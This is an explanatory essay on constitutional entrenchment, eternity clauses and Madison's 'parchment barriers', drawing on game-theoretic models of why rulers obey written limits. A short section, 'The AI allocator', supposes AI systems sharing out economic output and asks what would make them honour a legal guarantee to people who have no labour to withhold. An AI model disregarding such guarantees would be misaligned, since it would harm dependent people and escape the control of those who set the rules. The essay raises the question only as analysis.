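# Constitutional entrenchment, eternity clauses and the parchment-barrier problem

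## What does it mean to entrench a rule, and why do it?

Constitutional entrenchment means making some legal rules harder to change than others. Most countries entrench the rules that set up their government and a list of basic rights. They usually require more than a bare majority for any change, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum. Some constitutions go further with eternity clauses, which bar any amendment of certain rules. All of these devices are words on paper, and people have long doubted that words can restrain those who hold power. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, warned in 1788 that written limits could prove mere "parchment barriers", the phrase that gave the parchment-barrier problem its name.

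### Constitutions and ordinary laws

A constitution is a country's supreme law and overrides any ordinary law that conflicts with it. It creates the offices of government, divides power among them and lists rights they must respect. Legislatures pass ordinary laws, on matters such as tax rates or speed limits, usually by a simple majority of those voting. *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde 2017), a guide for people who draft constitutions, quotes the German jurist Dieter Grimm, who argues that changing the constitution should require a different procedure. If politicians can change it in the same way that they make everyday decisions, Grimm argues, the difference between the two disappears and the constitution loses its function.

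An amendment is a formal change to the constitution's text. Judicial review is the power of courts to set aside laws or official acts that conflict with that text. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* recounts the American dispute over flag burning, which involved both. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional protection of free speech covers burning the flag. Congress responded with an ordinary law, the Flag Protection Act, to punish people who deface the flag, and the Court struck that down too. Opponents of flag burning could then win only by amending the Constitution. They tried repeatedly, but Congress, which had passed the ordinary law without much trouble, never found enough votes for an amendment. One attempt fell a single vote short in the Senate, although every state had signalled that it would approve the change.

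### Degrees of entrenchment

Gilbert (2017) points out in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that entrenchment is relative. A law that takes a two-thirds vote to change is entrenched compared with one that takes a simple majority.

Israel's constitutional rules are among the least entrenched. The country has no single written constitution, only a set of Basic Laws, and its parliament, the Knesset, can pass a Basic Law by simple majority, like any other law. A few sections are harder to change. Extending the Knesset's term, for instance, takes the votes of 80 of its 120 members. Since 2018, changing the ban on transferring authority over Jerusalem to a foreign body has also taken 80 votes, but the section that sets that requirement can be changed with only 61. A majority of 61 could therefore lower the requirement and then change the ban.

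The next degree is the supermajority rule. South Africa's National Assembly can amend most of the constitution by a two-thirds majority, but amending the founding values in its first section, which include human dignity, non-racialism and universal suffrage, takes three quarters. Such rules are meant to make a government bargain with its opponents, since it can seldom reach the threshold alone. The difficulty also depends on whether the threshold is a share of the votes cast or of all members. Böckenförde imagines a chamber of 100 in which 60 members vote yes, 20 vote no and 20 abstain. The amendment would pass if it needed two thirds of the votes cast, because 60 is three quarters of 80, but it would fail if it needed two thirds of all members, which is 67.

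A constitution can also require several bodies to agree to an amendment. In the Czech Republic, three fifths of both houses of parliament must approve. After the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels in 2015 and 2016, the European Union moved to restrict semi-automatic weapons, and the Czech interior minister proposed a constitutional right to use firearms in defence of the state. The lower house passed the proposal by a wide margin, but it fell seven votes short in the Senate, where the largest party opposed it. Two Senate elections later, that party had shrunk from 25 seats to 3. A second attempt to put gun rights in the constitution passed in 2021, so the Senate had delayed the change by about four years.

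Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must pass a constitutional amendment twice in identical words, with a general election in between to allow time for reflection, according to its *Constitutional amendments pending decision*. On 20 May 2026 the Riksdag voted to make abortion a constitutional right, and on 11 November, after an election, the new members approved the change again, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). Both votes required only a simple majority, but under the existing rules, which the website ConstitutionNet summarises, a third of the members can force a referendum on a pending amendment.

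A week before the abortion vote, the Riksdag gave final approval to a stricter rule for amending the constitution, set out in its *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026). From 1 April 2027, at least half of all members must support an amendment in the first vote and two thirds in the second. The Riksdag added the right to abortion under the easier rule, but removing it after that date will require these larger majorities.

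Some countries put constitutional amendments to the voters. Ireland holds a referendum on every amendment, however small. Australia does too, and an amendment there needs a majority both nationally and in most of the states. A referendum may be a low hurdle where the law sets no minimum turnout. In 2001, Botswana approved several amendments on a turnout below 5 percent.

The eternity clause is the strongest form of entrenchment, because no majority of any size can lawfully override it. Böckenförde counts more than 70 constitutions that contain one. France's constitution protects the republican form of government from amendment, and Germany's protects basic human rights in the same way.

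### The arithmetic of Article V

Article V of the US Constitution requires both supermajorities and the consent of several bodies. Congress proposes an amendment by a two-thirds vote of each house, and three quarters of the states must then ratify (approve) it. Annenberg Classroom's *Article V* gives the number of votes needed at each step, from which we can calculate by subtraction how many can block an amendment. The figures for Congress assume that every member votes.

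| Body | Total | Fraction required | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | 435 | two thirds | 290 | 146 |
| Senate | 100 | two thirds | 67 | 34 |
| States | 50 | three quarters | 38 | 13 |

Three quarters of 50 is 37.5, so ratification requires 38 states. Thirteen states can therefore block an amendment that the other 37 want, and because each state counts once regardless of population, they can all be small. An amendment must also meet the requirement in all three rows. The flag-burning proposal, for example, had the states' support but failed in the Senate.

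Article V also lets 34 states demand a national convention to propose amendments, but the country has never used this method. Congress sent 26 of the 27 amendments so far to the state legislatures for ratification, according to EBSCO's *Constitutional amendment process*. It sent the other, the repeal of Prohibition, to special state conventions.

High thresholds not only block some changes but also shrink the ones that pass, and Gilbert thinks scholars had overlooked this second effect. For example, three legislators might have to set a tax that now stands at 1 percent, when one would like 2 percent, another 10 and the third 20. By majority vote they can move to 10, because two of the three prefer 10 to 1. If they must be unanimous, the first legislator will refuse such a large increase, and they may get no further than 2. If the three later come to want 3, 11 and 21 percent, the unanimous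 group can move again, from 2 to perhaps 3, but the other two members will be as unhappy as before. Gilbert concludes that when opinion keeps moving in one direction, an entrenched law may change constantly without ever catching up.

The result depends on the assumption that bargaining is difficult. If the legislator who wants 20 percent could easily bargain for the first one's consent, a larger step would pass. That seems quite possible with three people in a room, but the assumption looks safer for fifty state legislatures.

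### On paper and in practice

Everything so far concerns formal entrenchment, which is visible in the legal text. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) contrasts it with functional entrenchment, where politicians make a policy hard to undo without changing the rules for elections, repeal or amendment.

The US Social Security Act of 1935, which provides pensions for the old, is the standard example of a law entrenched by politics rather than by legal rules. Congress could repeal it like any other ordinary law. But Congress has kept the programme for some ninety years because, as President Franklin Roosevelt had hoped, millions of voters draw benefits and punish politicians who threaten those benefits.

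The opposite case is a rule that is very hard to change but that officials ignore. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870 after the Civil War, forbids the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Article V protects it as firmly as any other clause. Yet once federal troops had left the South, Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting for most of a century without needing to repeal the amendment. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, observes that when the majorities in power did not share the commitment to racial equality, that commitment dropped out of the working constitution, regardless of the text.

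Levinson cautions that a rule may last simply because nobody wants to change it. Laws against murder are as old as the American legal system, and no special device protects them; nearly everyone agrees with them. Long life alone is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment. Stronger evidence would be a rule that survived after people with power had turned against it. Even Social Security is not a clear example, since Levinson concedes that the public may simply have continued to like it.

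### Ulysses and the ropes

Gilbert lists the usual reasons for a majority to give up the power to change a rule whenever it likes. Stable laws let people plan their lives, and delay gives tempers time to cool. A country that has settled how it holds elections need not fight over the method before each one. Entrenchment also gives minorities some protection, since a bill of rights is meant to place certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities", as the Supreme Court put it in 1943. The motive may also be self-interested, as when a party that expects to lose the next election entrenches its own policies against the winners.

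Another reason to entrench a rule is the commitment problem. Sometimes a government would benefit if people believed its promise, but they don't, because they can see that it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Levinson borrows an illustration from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People expect it to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway, and the government ends up paying for dams. If it had been able to bind itself at the start, people would not have built there and it would not have had to pay.

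The classic example of binding oneself in advance comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, but he knows that hearing it will make him want to steer towards them. He therefore has his crew bind him to the mast while he is still in his right mind, and they row past the island as he struggles. Writers on politics have used such comparisons for centuries. Spinoza, in a passage that Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* quotes, likened a state's self-binding to a person's and cited the kings of Persia, who could not repeal laws once established.

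Elster points out that Ulysses not only had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears, so he was managing other people as well as himself. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one who later wants it undone. The scheme works because the crew are not tempted themselves, are stronger than a man tied to a mast, and stick to the first order.

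A private person who signs a contract has the state to hold him to it, but a state has no second state above it. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Lawyers tend to answer that courts bind the state, but judges command no army, so somebody must still explain why presidents and generals obey them. Yet such obedience is common. American presidents do not extend their own terms or jail all their opponents, as Seidman (2012) notes in *Parchment and Obligation*, a review of Levinson's article. Seidman lists some forces that might explain this, including the fear that rivals will retaliate in kind and the influence of groups that the existing rules have made strong, and doubts that these forces need a written constitution.

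### The AI allocator

The same puzzle would arise in a harsher form if an AI allocator (one or more AI systems) decided how to share output in an economy that no longer depended on human labour. Suppose the law guarantees everyone a share. Workers today can strike when an employer breaks a promise, which costs the employer money. People living on a guaranteed share would have no labour to withhold and no wage to fall back on, so they would depend on the guarantee being kept. Legislators could make its wording harder to change with a two-thirds rule, a referendum or an eternity clause, but the allocator would still need a reason, or a mechanism in its design, to act on it.

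## Why did Madison expect written guarantees to fail?

Madison had watched written guarantees fail in the American states. After 1776 most of the states wrote new constitutions that divided power among branches, and many also listed rights. Madison spent three years in Virginia's legislature under one of these constitutions. He left convinced that a written limit does little unless somebody has the strength and a motive to defend it. Much of his constitutional thinking from 1787 to 1789 was about who could defend such limits.

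### The legislative vortex

The colonists entered the Revolution trusting their elected assemblies. They feared the king and his governors, as Rakove (1991) explains in *Parchment Barriers and the Politics of Rights*, and saw representation as the first defence of every other right. The war strained that trust. State assemblies had to pass far more laws, and more burdensome ones, than colonial assemblies ever had, according to Rakove's *The Invention of American Constitutionalism* (2026), and criticism of the new governments grew. Laws that issued paper money or let debtors delay payment alarmed Madison in particular, because he thought majorities were using them to take minorities' property.

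Madison turned this experience into an argument in *The Federalist 48*, one of the essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to win support for the proposed US Constitution. A New York newspaper printed it on 1 February 1788. Madison asks whether it is enough to mark the boundaries between the branches and trust to "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". Most state constitutions had relied on such barriers, and he thought their legislatures had taken more power anyway. A legislature's powers are broad and hard to define, so it can present a seizure of power as ordinary lawmaking. It also controls taxation and influences the pay of judges and executive officers, who then hesitate to resist it. The men who wrote the state constitutions had guarded against kings but forgotten that an assembly could gather the same powers.

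One of Madison's two examples is Virginia, whose constitution said that the three branches should be separate. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the assembly decided disputes that belonged in the courts and was getting used to directing the executive. He warned that despotism by its 173 members would surely be as oppressive as despotism by one person. He expected no opposition from judges and executive officers, because they depended on the assembly for their salaries and, in some cases, their jobs.

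Pennsylvania's Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the government had followed the constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, as the constitution required. The legislature had also violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, and taken over cases that belonged to the courts. Madison blamed some of these breaches on the war and most on the government's bad design.

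This evidence covers only two states, and neither witness was neutral. Jefferson had led the branch that he said the assembly was controlling. Four days later, in *The Federalist 50*, Madison described the Council as split into two hostile parties, whose leading members were judging measures they had earlier supported or opposed in government. He could still use its findings, since both parties accepted most of the facts. But he knew of no case in which the Council's rulings had changed the legislature's conduct. In one dispute the legislature rejected the Council's reading of the constitution and prevailed.

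### Appeals to the people

Jefferson had suggested appealing to the voters. Under his draft constitution for Virginia, any two of the three branches could summon a convention to correct a breach if two thirds of the members of each agreed. *The Federalist 49*, which most scholars attribute to Madison, accepts that such a route should stay open for "certain great and extraordinary occasions" but rejects it as a regular defence.

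The legislature could prevent a convention by winning over one of the other branches, or even a third of its members. If a convention did meet, the legislature would probably win there too, which Madison considered the greatest objection. Judges and executive officers are few, and most voters never meet them, whereas legislators live among the voters and have friends and relatives everywhere. The popularity that got them elected to the legislature would also win them seats in the convention, where they would judge their own conduct.

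Madison also worried that frequent appeals to the people would weaken their respect for old institutions, since each appeal would imply that the government was defective. He thought a "nation of philosophers" would obey good laws because they were good, but any other nation would also need habit. This argument implies that written guarantees can have some force once they are old. He made a similar argument in 1790, in reply to Jefferson's proposal that laws should lapse with each generation.

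### Ambition against ambition

Madison's own remedy, in *The Federalist 51*, was to design the government so that its branches would restrain each other. Each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. Its members also need "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the other branches. A president with a veto has the means to resist Congress, and one who enjoys the powers of the office has a motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. He expected officials to defend their own positions rather than to act from love of liberty, and the public to benefit as a side effect.

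Because the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, Madison wanted to split it into two houses, chosen in different ways, and to strengthen the executive against it. Dividing power between the national government and the states would also let each level check the other.

These arrangements protect the branches from one another, but they do little for a minority if most of the people want to oppress it. Madison rejected the idea of protecting minorities through an authority independent of the people, such as a hereditary king, because a king might side with the majority or turn on everybody. He relied instead on the size and variety of a large republic, which would contain so many economic interests and religious sects that a majority of the whole country would seldom agree on an injustice.

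Madison had wanted stronger protection than the Constitution gave. At the 1787 convention, he argued for a national veto over state laws and for a council of judges and executive officers that could block bills before they took effect. The delegates rejected both. In a 1991 essay, Rakove connects these proposals with Madison's low opinion of bills of rights. Madison thought that a legislature intent on injustice could always find a method that a list of prohibitions had missed, so he preferred a veto that could apply to any law.

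### Where the real power lies

Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, liked much of the new Constitution but objected that it had no bill of rights. In a December 1787 letter, included in Solomon's *Madison-Jefferson Letters on Advisability of a Bill of Rights, 1787-1789*, he told Madison that people had a right to one "against every government on earth". Madison gave his fullest answer in a letter of 17 October 1788, after the states had ratified the Constitution.

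Madison claimed that he had always favoured a bill of rights, but he gave four reasons for not thinking its absence a serious defect. The federal government would have only limited powers, and jealous state governments would keep watch on it. A written right might be worded too narrowly, especially on religion, since some New Englanders had already complained that the Constitution's ban on religious tests for office opened the door to "Jews Turks & infidels". Finally, experience showed that majorities had broken these "parchment barriers" in every state, and in Virginia he had seen the bill of rights violated "in every instance where it has been opposed ...".

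Madison's main example is odd because the right survived. Virginia's Declaration of Rights protected freedom of conscience, yet in the mid-1780s the legislature considered a tax to pay teachers of Christianity. Madison organised the opposition, and the bill failed. He told Jefferson that it would have passed if most Virginians had wanted it, and that it would still pass if most of them belonged to a single sect. Leibiger (1993), in *James Madison and Amendments to the Constitution, 1787-1789*, also credits religious diversity, rather than the Declaration, with stopping the tax. Madison's judgement deserves weight because he ran the campaign and knew the votes, but it concerns what would have happened, and he did not consider whether the Declaration had helped to turn some Virginians against the tax.

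He concluded from these cases that the danger of oppression lies wherever the real power lies. In America the majority held that power, so people had less to fear from officials who defied the voters than from officials who did what most voters wanted.

The rule led him to distinguish between monarchies and republics. A king is weaker than his subjects would be if they acted together, but they seldom do. A solemn charter of rights gives them a common standard for judging what the king does, and it can serve as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community". For example, if a charter forbids the king to tax without parliament's consent and he imposes a tax by decree, everyone learns at the same moment that he has broken it. Knowing this gives him reason to hold back. In a republic, the majority has the votes and the physical strength, so a minority that points to the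 charter has no stronger force to call on.

Madison expected written guarantees to fail most clearly in emergencies. Jefferson wanted "the eternal & unremitting force of the habeas corpus laws", which let prisoners make the government justify their detention before a judge. Madison replied that if a rebellion frightened both the public and the government into suspending these laws, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". He therefore advised against absolute rules that an emergency might override, since repeated violations would weaken them in ordinary times too. Levinson calls the example prescient. Lincoln did suspend habeas corpus in the Civil War, though the Constitution allows suspension in a rebellion, and the dispute was largely over whether he could order it without Congress.

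Even so, Madison saw two uses for a bill of rights in a republic. Its principles might gradually become part of what the nation believes and so counteract "the impulses of interest and passion". And if the government turned against the people, a danger he thought slight in America, the text would give them grounds to appeal to the community, much as it would under a king.

### Judges as guardians

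Madison's letter took four months to reach Paris. Jefferson replied on 15 March 1789 that Madison had left out an argument for a bill of rights, "the legal check which it puts into the hands of the judiciary". Jefferson thought that learned, honest and independent judges would resist popular clamour for something wrong. He also thought that the states' jealousy, on which Madison relied, would work better with a bill of rights, because the states would need a text against which to test federal acts. He conceded that such guarantees sometimes fail but compared them to an extra brace that may keep a building standing. For the time being, he feared the legislatures most, as Madison did. He predicted that the tyranny of the executive would come in its turn, but "at a remote period".

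Madison, by then a member of the House of Representatives, proposed the amendments that became the Bill of Rights in a speech there on 8 June 1789. He still thought the greatest danger came from the majority of the people and admitted that "paper barriers" against it were weak, but he argued that they might win some respect and rouse public opinion. He then added Jefferson's point that if the Constitution listed these rights, independent courts would consider themselves guardians of those rights and become "an impenetrable bulwark" against the legislature and the executive. He also expected the state legislatures to keep watch.

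Madison's description of the courts as an "impenetrable bulwark" is hard to reconcile with his argument in a letter eight months earlier that a republic contains no force stronger than the majority. At the 1787 convention he had doubted that courts were strong enough on their own to strike down the laws of an elected legislature. Rakove thinks Madison still expected little from the courts in the short run and hoped mainly for a slow change in public opinion. In a private note of December 1791, Madison wrote that a bill of rights "acquires efficacy as time sanctifies" it.

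Historians disagree about how far Madison had changed his mind. He had won his seat in February 1789 by 1,308 votes to 972, after assuring a Baptist pastor in writing that he supported amendments, and one senator joked that he had "got frightened in Virginia". Rakove thinks Madison grudgingly accepted political necessity. Leibiger thinks he changed his mind slowly but genuinely, and notes that two of his proposals had not come from any state's ratifying convention, so he was not merely placating critics. One of the two would have barred the states from violating freedom of conscience, freedom of the press or jury trial in criminal cases. Madison called it the most valuable on the list, but the Senate rejected it. That proposal fits either reading, since it aimed at the state majorities he had feared all along. He changed what he said about power less than what he said about amendments, and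 even in June 1789 he was looking for people who would defend the text.

### Structure is written down too

Madison trusted the design of the government more than he trusted lists of rights. But that design is also written in the Constitution's text, which creates the two houses of Congress, the president's veto and the life tenure of federal judges. A majority strong enough to ignore a clause protecting the press might also ignore the clauses about judges or the veto.

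Madison's own evidence suggests that structural rules can fail just as other written guarantees do. Virginia's assembly overran the separation of the three branches, which was itself a structural rule. Pennsylvania's constitution fixed judges' salaries, the kind of protection that *The Federalist 51* recommends, and the legislature changed them anyway. Madison could have answered that Pennsylvania had a one-house legislature and an executive run by a committee, so nobody in its government was well placed to resist. That might explain Pennsylvania, but it does not explain why a majority that resented a second house or a strong president would leave them in place.

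Levinson observes that Madison's scheme needs officials whose interests match the constitution's aims and institutions that their opponents cannot easily remove, and that Madison explained neither. Levinson thinks the forces that keep political arrangements in place may protect institutions more than particular policies, but Madison never said why structure should be safer than rights.

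## Why would a powerful actor obey a written limit?

Courts cannot fully explain why powerful actors obey, because the written constitution creates them too, just as it creates the separate branches that Madison relied on. Levinson quotes another scholar, who asks why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels."

Powerful actors sometimes don't obey written limits. After losing the elections of 1800, the Federalist Party tried to keep its influence through the courts before it left office. Jefferson had urged Madison in 1789 to trust judges to guard rights, but as president he complained that his opponents had "retired into the judiciary as a stronghold". His allies in Congress repealed the Federalists' Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into keeping quiet.

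Madison's scheme needed two things that he left unexplained. Levinson calls them incentive compatibility, meaning that officials' own interests lead them to do what the constitution requires, and institutional stability, meaning that opponents of an arrangement cannot easily get rid of it. Most theories of political commitment deal with the first condition and take the second for granted.

For example, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that Britain's elite extended the vote in the nineteenth century because it feared revolution. A bare promise to share wealth would not have calmed the crowds, because the elite could have taken the money back once people went home. The vote gave poorer people a lasting say over policy, and their obvious interest in redistribution meets the first condition. But Levinson asks how the poor could have kept up enough pressure to protect the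 vote if they could not keep up enough to protect the payments.

### What keeps an institution in place

Levinson collects several answers from economics and political science, one of which is coordination. Drivers care much less about which side of the road they use than about all using the same side, and political groups can be in a similar position. A party that loses an election may accept the result because fighting it might lead to civil war, which could be far worse for the party than a few years in opposition. People are more likely to keep an existing arrangement, even one they would not have chosen, when the conflict over it would be worse and a replacement would be harder to agree on.

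Reciprocity can also protect an institution. Suppose two parties expect to take turns in office. Each would like to fill the courts with loyal judges while it governs, but knows that the other would do the same, so both may prefer to leave the judges independent. The bargain holds only if both parties care enough about the future, can tell when the other has broken the terms, and see no fixed end to their rivalry. A party that expects never to lose again has no such reason for restraint. Reputation works in a similar way, because others may refuse to deal with a government that breaks its word to one partner.

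People also invest in the institutions they have. Parties organised around a federal system would have to rebuild if the country abolished its states, and advocacy groups that have spent years learning to win lawsuits have a stake in the courts' power. These investments grow with time. Levinson compares them to a home, which is harder to leave after several decades than after one year.

An institution may also create its own defenders. Once a group has the vote, neither its members nor the politicians they elect will want to take it away. Politicians can use the same process for private ends. James Michael Curley was mayor of Boston four times in the early twentieth century. On one account that Levinson cites, he used inflammatory speeches and harsh redistribution to encourage the city's old Protestant elite to move out, which left him with a friendlier electorate. Finally, people get used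 to the arrangements they live under and may stop thinking of them as a choice.

Levinson admits that all of this can protect a particular policy as well as an institution, so it does not explain why structure should be safer than rights. He proposes that people judge an institution mainly by the decisions they expect from it, most of which nobody can foresee. A party that loses a vote in the Senate this year may win one there next year, so it hesitates to abolish the Senate. The winners and losers from a particular benefit are much easier to identify, and its opponents know what they would gain by ending it. If Levinson is right, a clause that fixes a payment is more vulnerable than the body that decides on payments. The argument is weaker where one group expects to lose nearly every decision, because that group can foresee the institution's decisions fairly well.

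### One ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models coordination as a game between one ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and either respects everyone's rights or violates those of one or both groups, for instance by seizing property. Each group then decides whether to acquiesce or to challenge the ruler, without knowing what the other will do. A challenge is burdensome, and it succeeds only if both groups join it, in which case the ruler loses power.

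The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Weingast's own. Holding office is worth 6 to the ruler, and each group starts with 8. If the ruler seizes property from group A, A loses 4 and the ruler gains 3, because 1 is wasted. Any group that challenges the ruler loses 1 by doing so. A successful challenge returns A's property and leaves the ruler with nothing.

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
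|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler respects both groups' rights | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The ruler takes from A, and nobody challenges | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| The ruler takes from A, and only A challenges | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| The ruler takes from A, and only B challenges | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| The ruler takes from A, and both challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Whatever A does, B is better off by 1 if it stays out. A knows this and would lose another 1 by challenging alone, so it gives in too. The ruler keeps the property, even though the two groups could have prevented the seizure together. The ruler can also buy B's loyalty by giving it 1 of the 3 it seized. B then has 9 and the ruler has 8, which is still more than the 6 from honest rule.

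If the game continues, B must also consider that abandoning A now may leave it to face the ruler alone later. B loses 1 by helping now and would lose 4 if the ruler seized its property in the next round. Counting only that next round, and assuming that helping A would prevent the seizure, B should help if it thinks its chance of being the next victim is above one in four. A group that feels sure the ruler will never turn on it has no selfish reason to help anyone. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, makes the related argument that law is easier to sustain over the long term when it treats people more equally.

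Even groups willing to resist need to expect each other to act. They may also disagree about what counts as a breach, since a tax that one group considers robbery may seem fair to the other. Weingast doubts that citizens can easily settle such differences on their own. A written rule can help by serving as a focal point, a publicly known limit that lets both groups recognise the same violation.

A written rule can deter a ruler without changing any of the payoffs. Suppose the ruler takes 4 from both groups at once. A group that challenges ends up with 7 if the other joins and 3 if it doesn't, while a group that acquiesces has 4. Challenging is worthwhile if the group thinks the other is more than 25 percent likely to join. Where nobody has agreed on a limit, each group might put that chance at 10 percent, and both would acquiesce. If the constitution forbids seizures by decree, and everyone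 knows that everyone else has read it, each might put the chance at 50 percent, and both would challenge. The ruler can foresee this and may leave the property alone. Madison had the same mechanism in mind when he called a charter of rights a "signal" for uniting a king's subjects.

Weingast applies the framework to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s the Crown drove its Whig opponents out of many town governments, and the Tories, who supported the Crown, largely went along. James II then turned on the Tories too, replacing many of them in office and putting seven Anglican bishops on trial. In 1688 leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed complaints against James and condemned, among other things, suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. A later ruler who did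 either would be violating a limit that both parties had agreed on. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) also uses the Revolution as a main example of how constitutions often come out of crises.

The American election of 1800 is harder to explain by self-interest, because some voters punished their own side. Weingast writes, in a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, that enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson that their party had used its powers illegitimately, and they helped remove President John Adams. These voters were in B's position, since the government had not targeted them, but they acted anyway.

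A text becomes a focal point only if people believe that others will act on it, and creating that belief is much harder than drafting the text. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), a review article that Weingast co-wrote, refers to two decades of largely failed efforts to build the rule of law in poor countries and countries in transition.

### When a breach pays

We can reduce the ruler's side of the problem to one condition, again as an illustration. Let G be what the ruler gains from a breach that goes unpunished, L what the ruler loses if the citizens remove the ruler from office, and p the probability that they do so. A breach then brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so its expected value is

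(1 − p)G − pL = G − p(G + L).

A ruler who cares only about this sum complies when it is negative, which happens when p is greater than G/(G + L). In the game above, G = 3 and L = 6, so the threshold is one third.

| Probability of removal (p) | Expected value of a breach | The ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.5 | complies |
| 0.33 (one third) | 0 | indifferent |
| 0.20 | 1.2 | breaches |
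| 0.10 | 2.1 | breaches |
| 0 | 3 | breaches |

A heavier penalty can make up for a lower probability, but only up to a point. To deter the ruler, L must exceed G(1 − p)/p, which is 27 when p is 10 percent and 297 when p is 1 percent. As p approaches zero, the necessary penalty grows without limit, and at zero no penalty is large enough. A constitution could threaten a usurper with death and still be only a parchment barrier if nobody would carry out the sentence.

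Thomas Reed, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was in roughly this position in 1890. Minority-party members were blocking business by sitting in the chamber and refusing to answer the roll, so too few counted as present. Reed had them counted anyway and refused to let members speak if he thought they only wanted to delay. According to *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, neither step had any basis in the House's rules, and Reed knew it. A majority of the House supported him, so nobody punished him.

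In the formula p is fixed, but real rulers try to lower it. They can divide their opponents, as the ruler in the game does by paying B, or choose a breach that citizens will find hard to recognise. A large L may encourage them to do this. Weingast points out, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that giving up power is dangerous where people lack liberty, and that this danger leads governments to stifle the opposition. A ruler who expects prison after leaving office therefore has more reason to keep p low, as well as more reason to obey the law if p is high.

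### Rulers who need helpers

Officials, as well as citizens, can make it harder for a ruler to breach a written limit. A ruler who wants to seize property needs officials to sign the orders and police to carry them out. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model these administrators and find two reasons for them to refuse. They may expect a later government to punish them for obeying. Each administrator also considers what the others will do. A policeman who thinks that all his colleagues will obey an illegal order may see little point in refusing alone, but if a law leads each of them to expect the others to refuse, it can lead them all to refuse. The law then coordinates administrators much as Weingast's focal point coordinates the two groups.

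Rulers may even want people around who can depose them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, derives this from the difficulty of recruiting supporters. Myerson imagines an island that yields a steady income to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler must defeat each one in battle or lose the island. A leader needs captains to win, and the side with more of them has the better chance. The captains fight first and collect their reward afterwards, so they have to trust the leader to pay once the danger has passed.

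Myerson gives a numerical example. The island yields 90 a year, if we take a year as the unit of time, and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts future income at 5 percent a year. The lowest annual pay for which a captain will fight is

Y = c(δ + λ)/p,

where c is the cost of a battle, δ the discount rate, λ the yearly rate of challenges and p now the chance of winning. With 30 captains on each side, the chance of winning is one half, and Y is 5 × (0.05 + 0.2)/0.5, or 2.5. Thirty captains therefore cost 75 a year, which leaves the leader 15.

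The captains need to know whether the leader will really hand over the 75. A leader who keeps the promise gets 15 a year and risks losing a future battle, which Myerson's formulas value at 100. Suppose that cheated captains can only stay at home when the next challenger comes. A leader who stops paying keeps all 90 a year until then, which is worth 360. The leader would therefore cheat, and because the captains know this, nobody fights for the leader in the first place.

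Now suppose that the captains meet regularly, hear at once when the leader cheats any of them, and can remove the leader immediately. The leader then gains nothing by cheating, while keeping the promise is still worth 100, so the captains can believe the promise. Myerson calls this body a strong court, meaning a royal court rather than a court of law. In this example, a leader with a weak court, whose members can only withhold support in the next battle, cannot raise any force once rivals have more than about 16 captains. An absolute ruler, whose captains do not even hear about each other's treatment, cannot do so against more than about 12. A leader with a strong court can recruit against as many as 38. Competition for power thus favours leaders who have given their supporters the means to depose them.

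A written constitution can constrain a leader if supporters would take a violation of it as a sign that the leader will soon cheat them too. The leader then has to respect it to keep their trust. Myerson thinks supporters make this connection most naturally when the leader has regularly proclaimed obedience to the constitution while winning them over, since a breach would then be a shocking change of behaviour.

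The protection may not extend beyond insiders, because a leader can cheat people whom the courtiers regard as outsiders without losing trust at court. The insiders may also want to keep their group small. If the captains share power and income equally, each new member reduces everyone else's share, and in the example they settle on a group of 18 instead of 30. Myerson observes that states have often extended political rights to more people when war forced them to seek the loyalty of larger armies.

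Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, who terrorised their own courtiers, do not fit the model easily. Myerson treats such tyrannies as exceptions that arise only when early supporters misjudge their leader. That seems a fair explanation of how a tyrant gets recruits, but it gives them no remedy afterwards, when suspicion keeps them from acting together. The model also assumes that the regime will one day face a challenge it can survive only with voluntary help. A ruler who no longer needed help would have no reason to accept a strong court.

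### English kings and their creditors

In 1989 Weingast and the economist Douglass North published the best-known historical case for the view that a government can gain by limiting its own power. In Levinson's summary, English kings before 1688 could seize property and refuse to repay loans, and concern for their reputation did not reliably stop them. After the Glorious Revolution, Parliament controlled the Crown's finances and the judges became independent, so the Crown could no longer default. Lenders now had reason to expect repayment, and the government could borrow far more, at lower interest.

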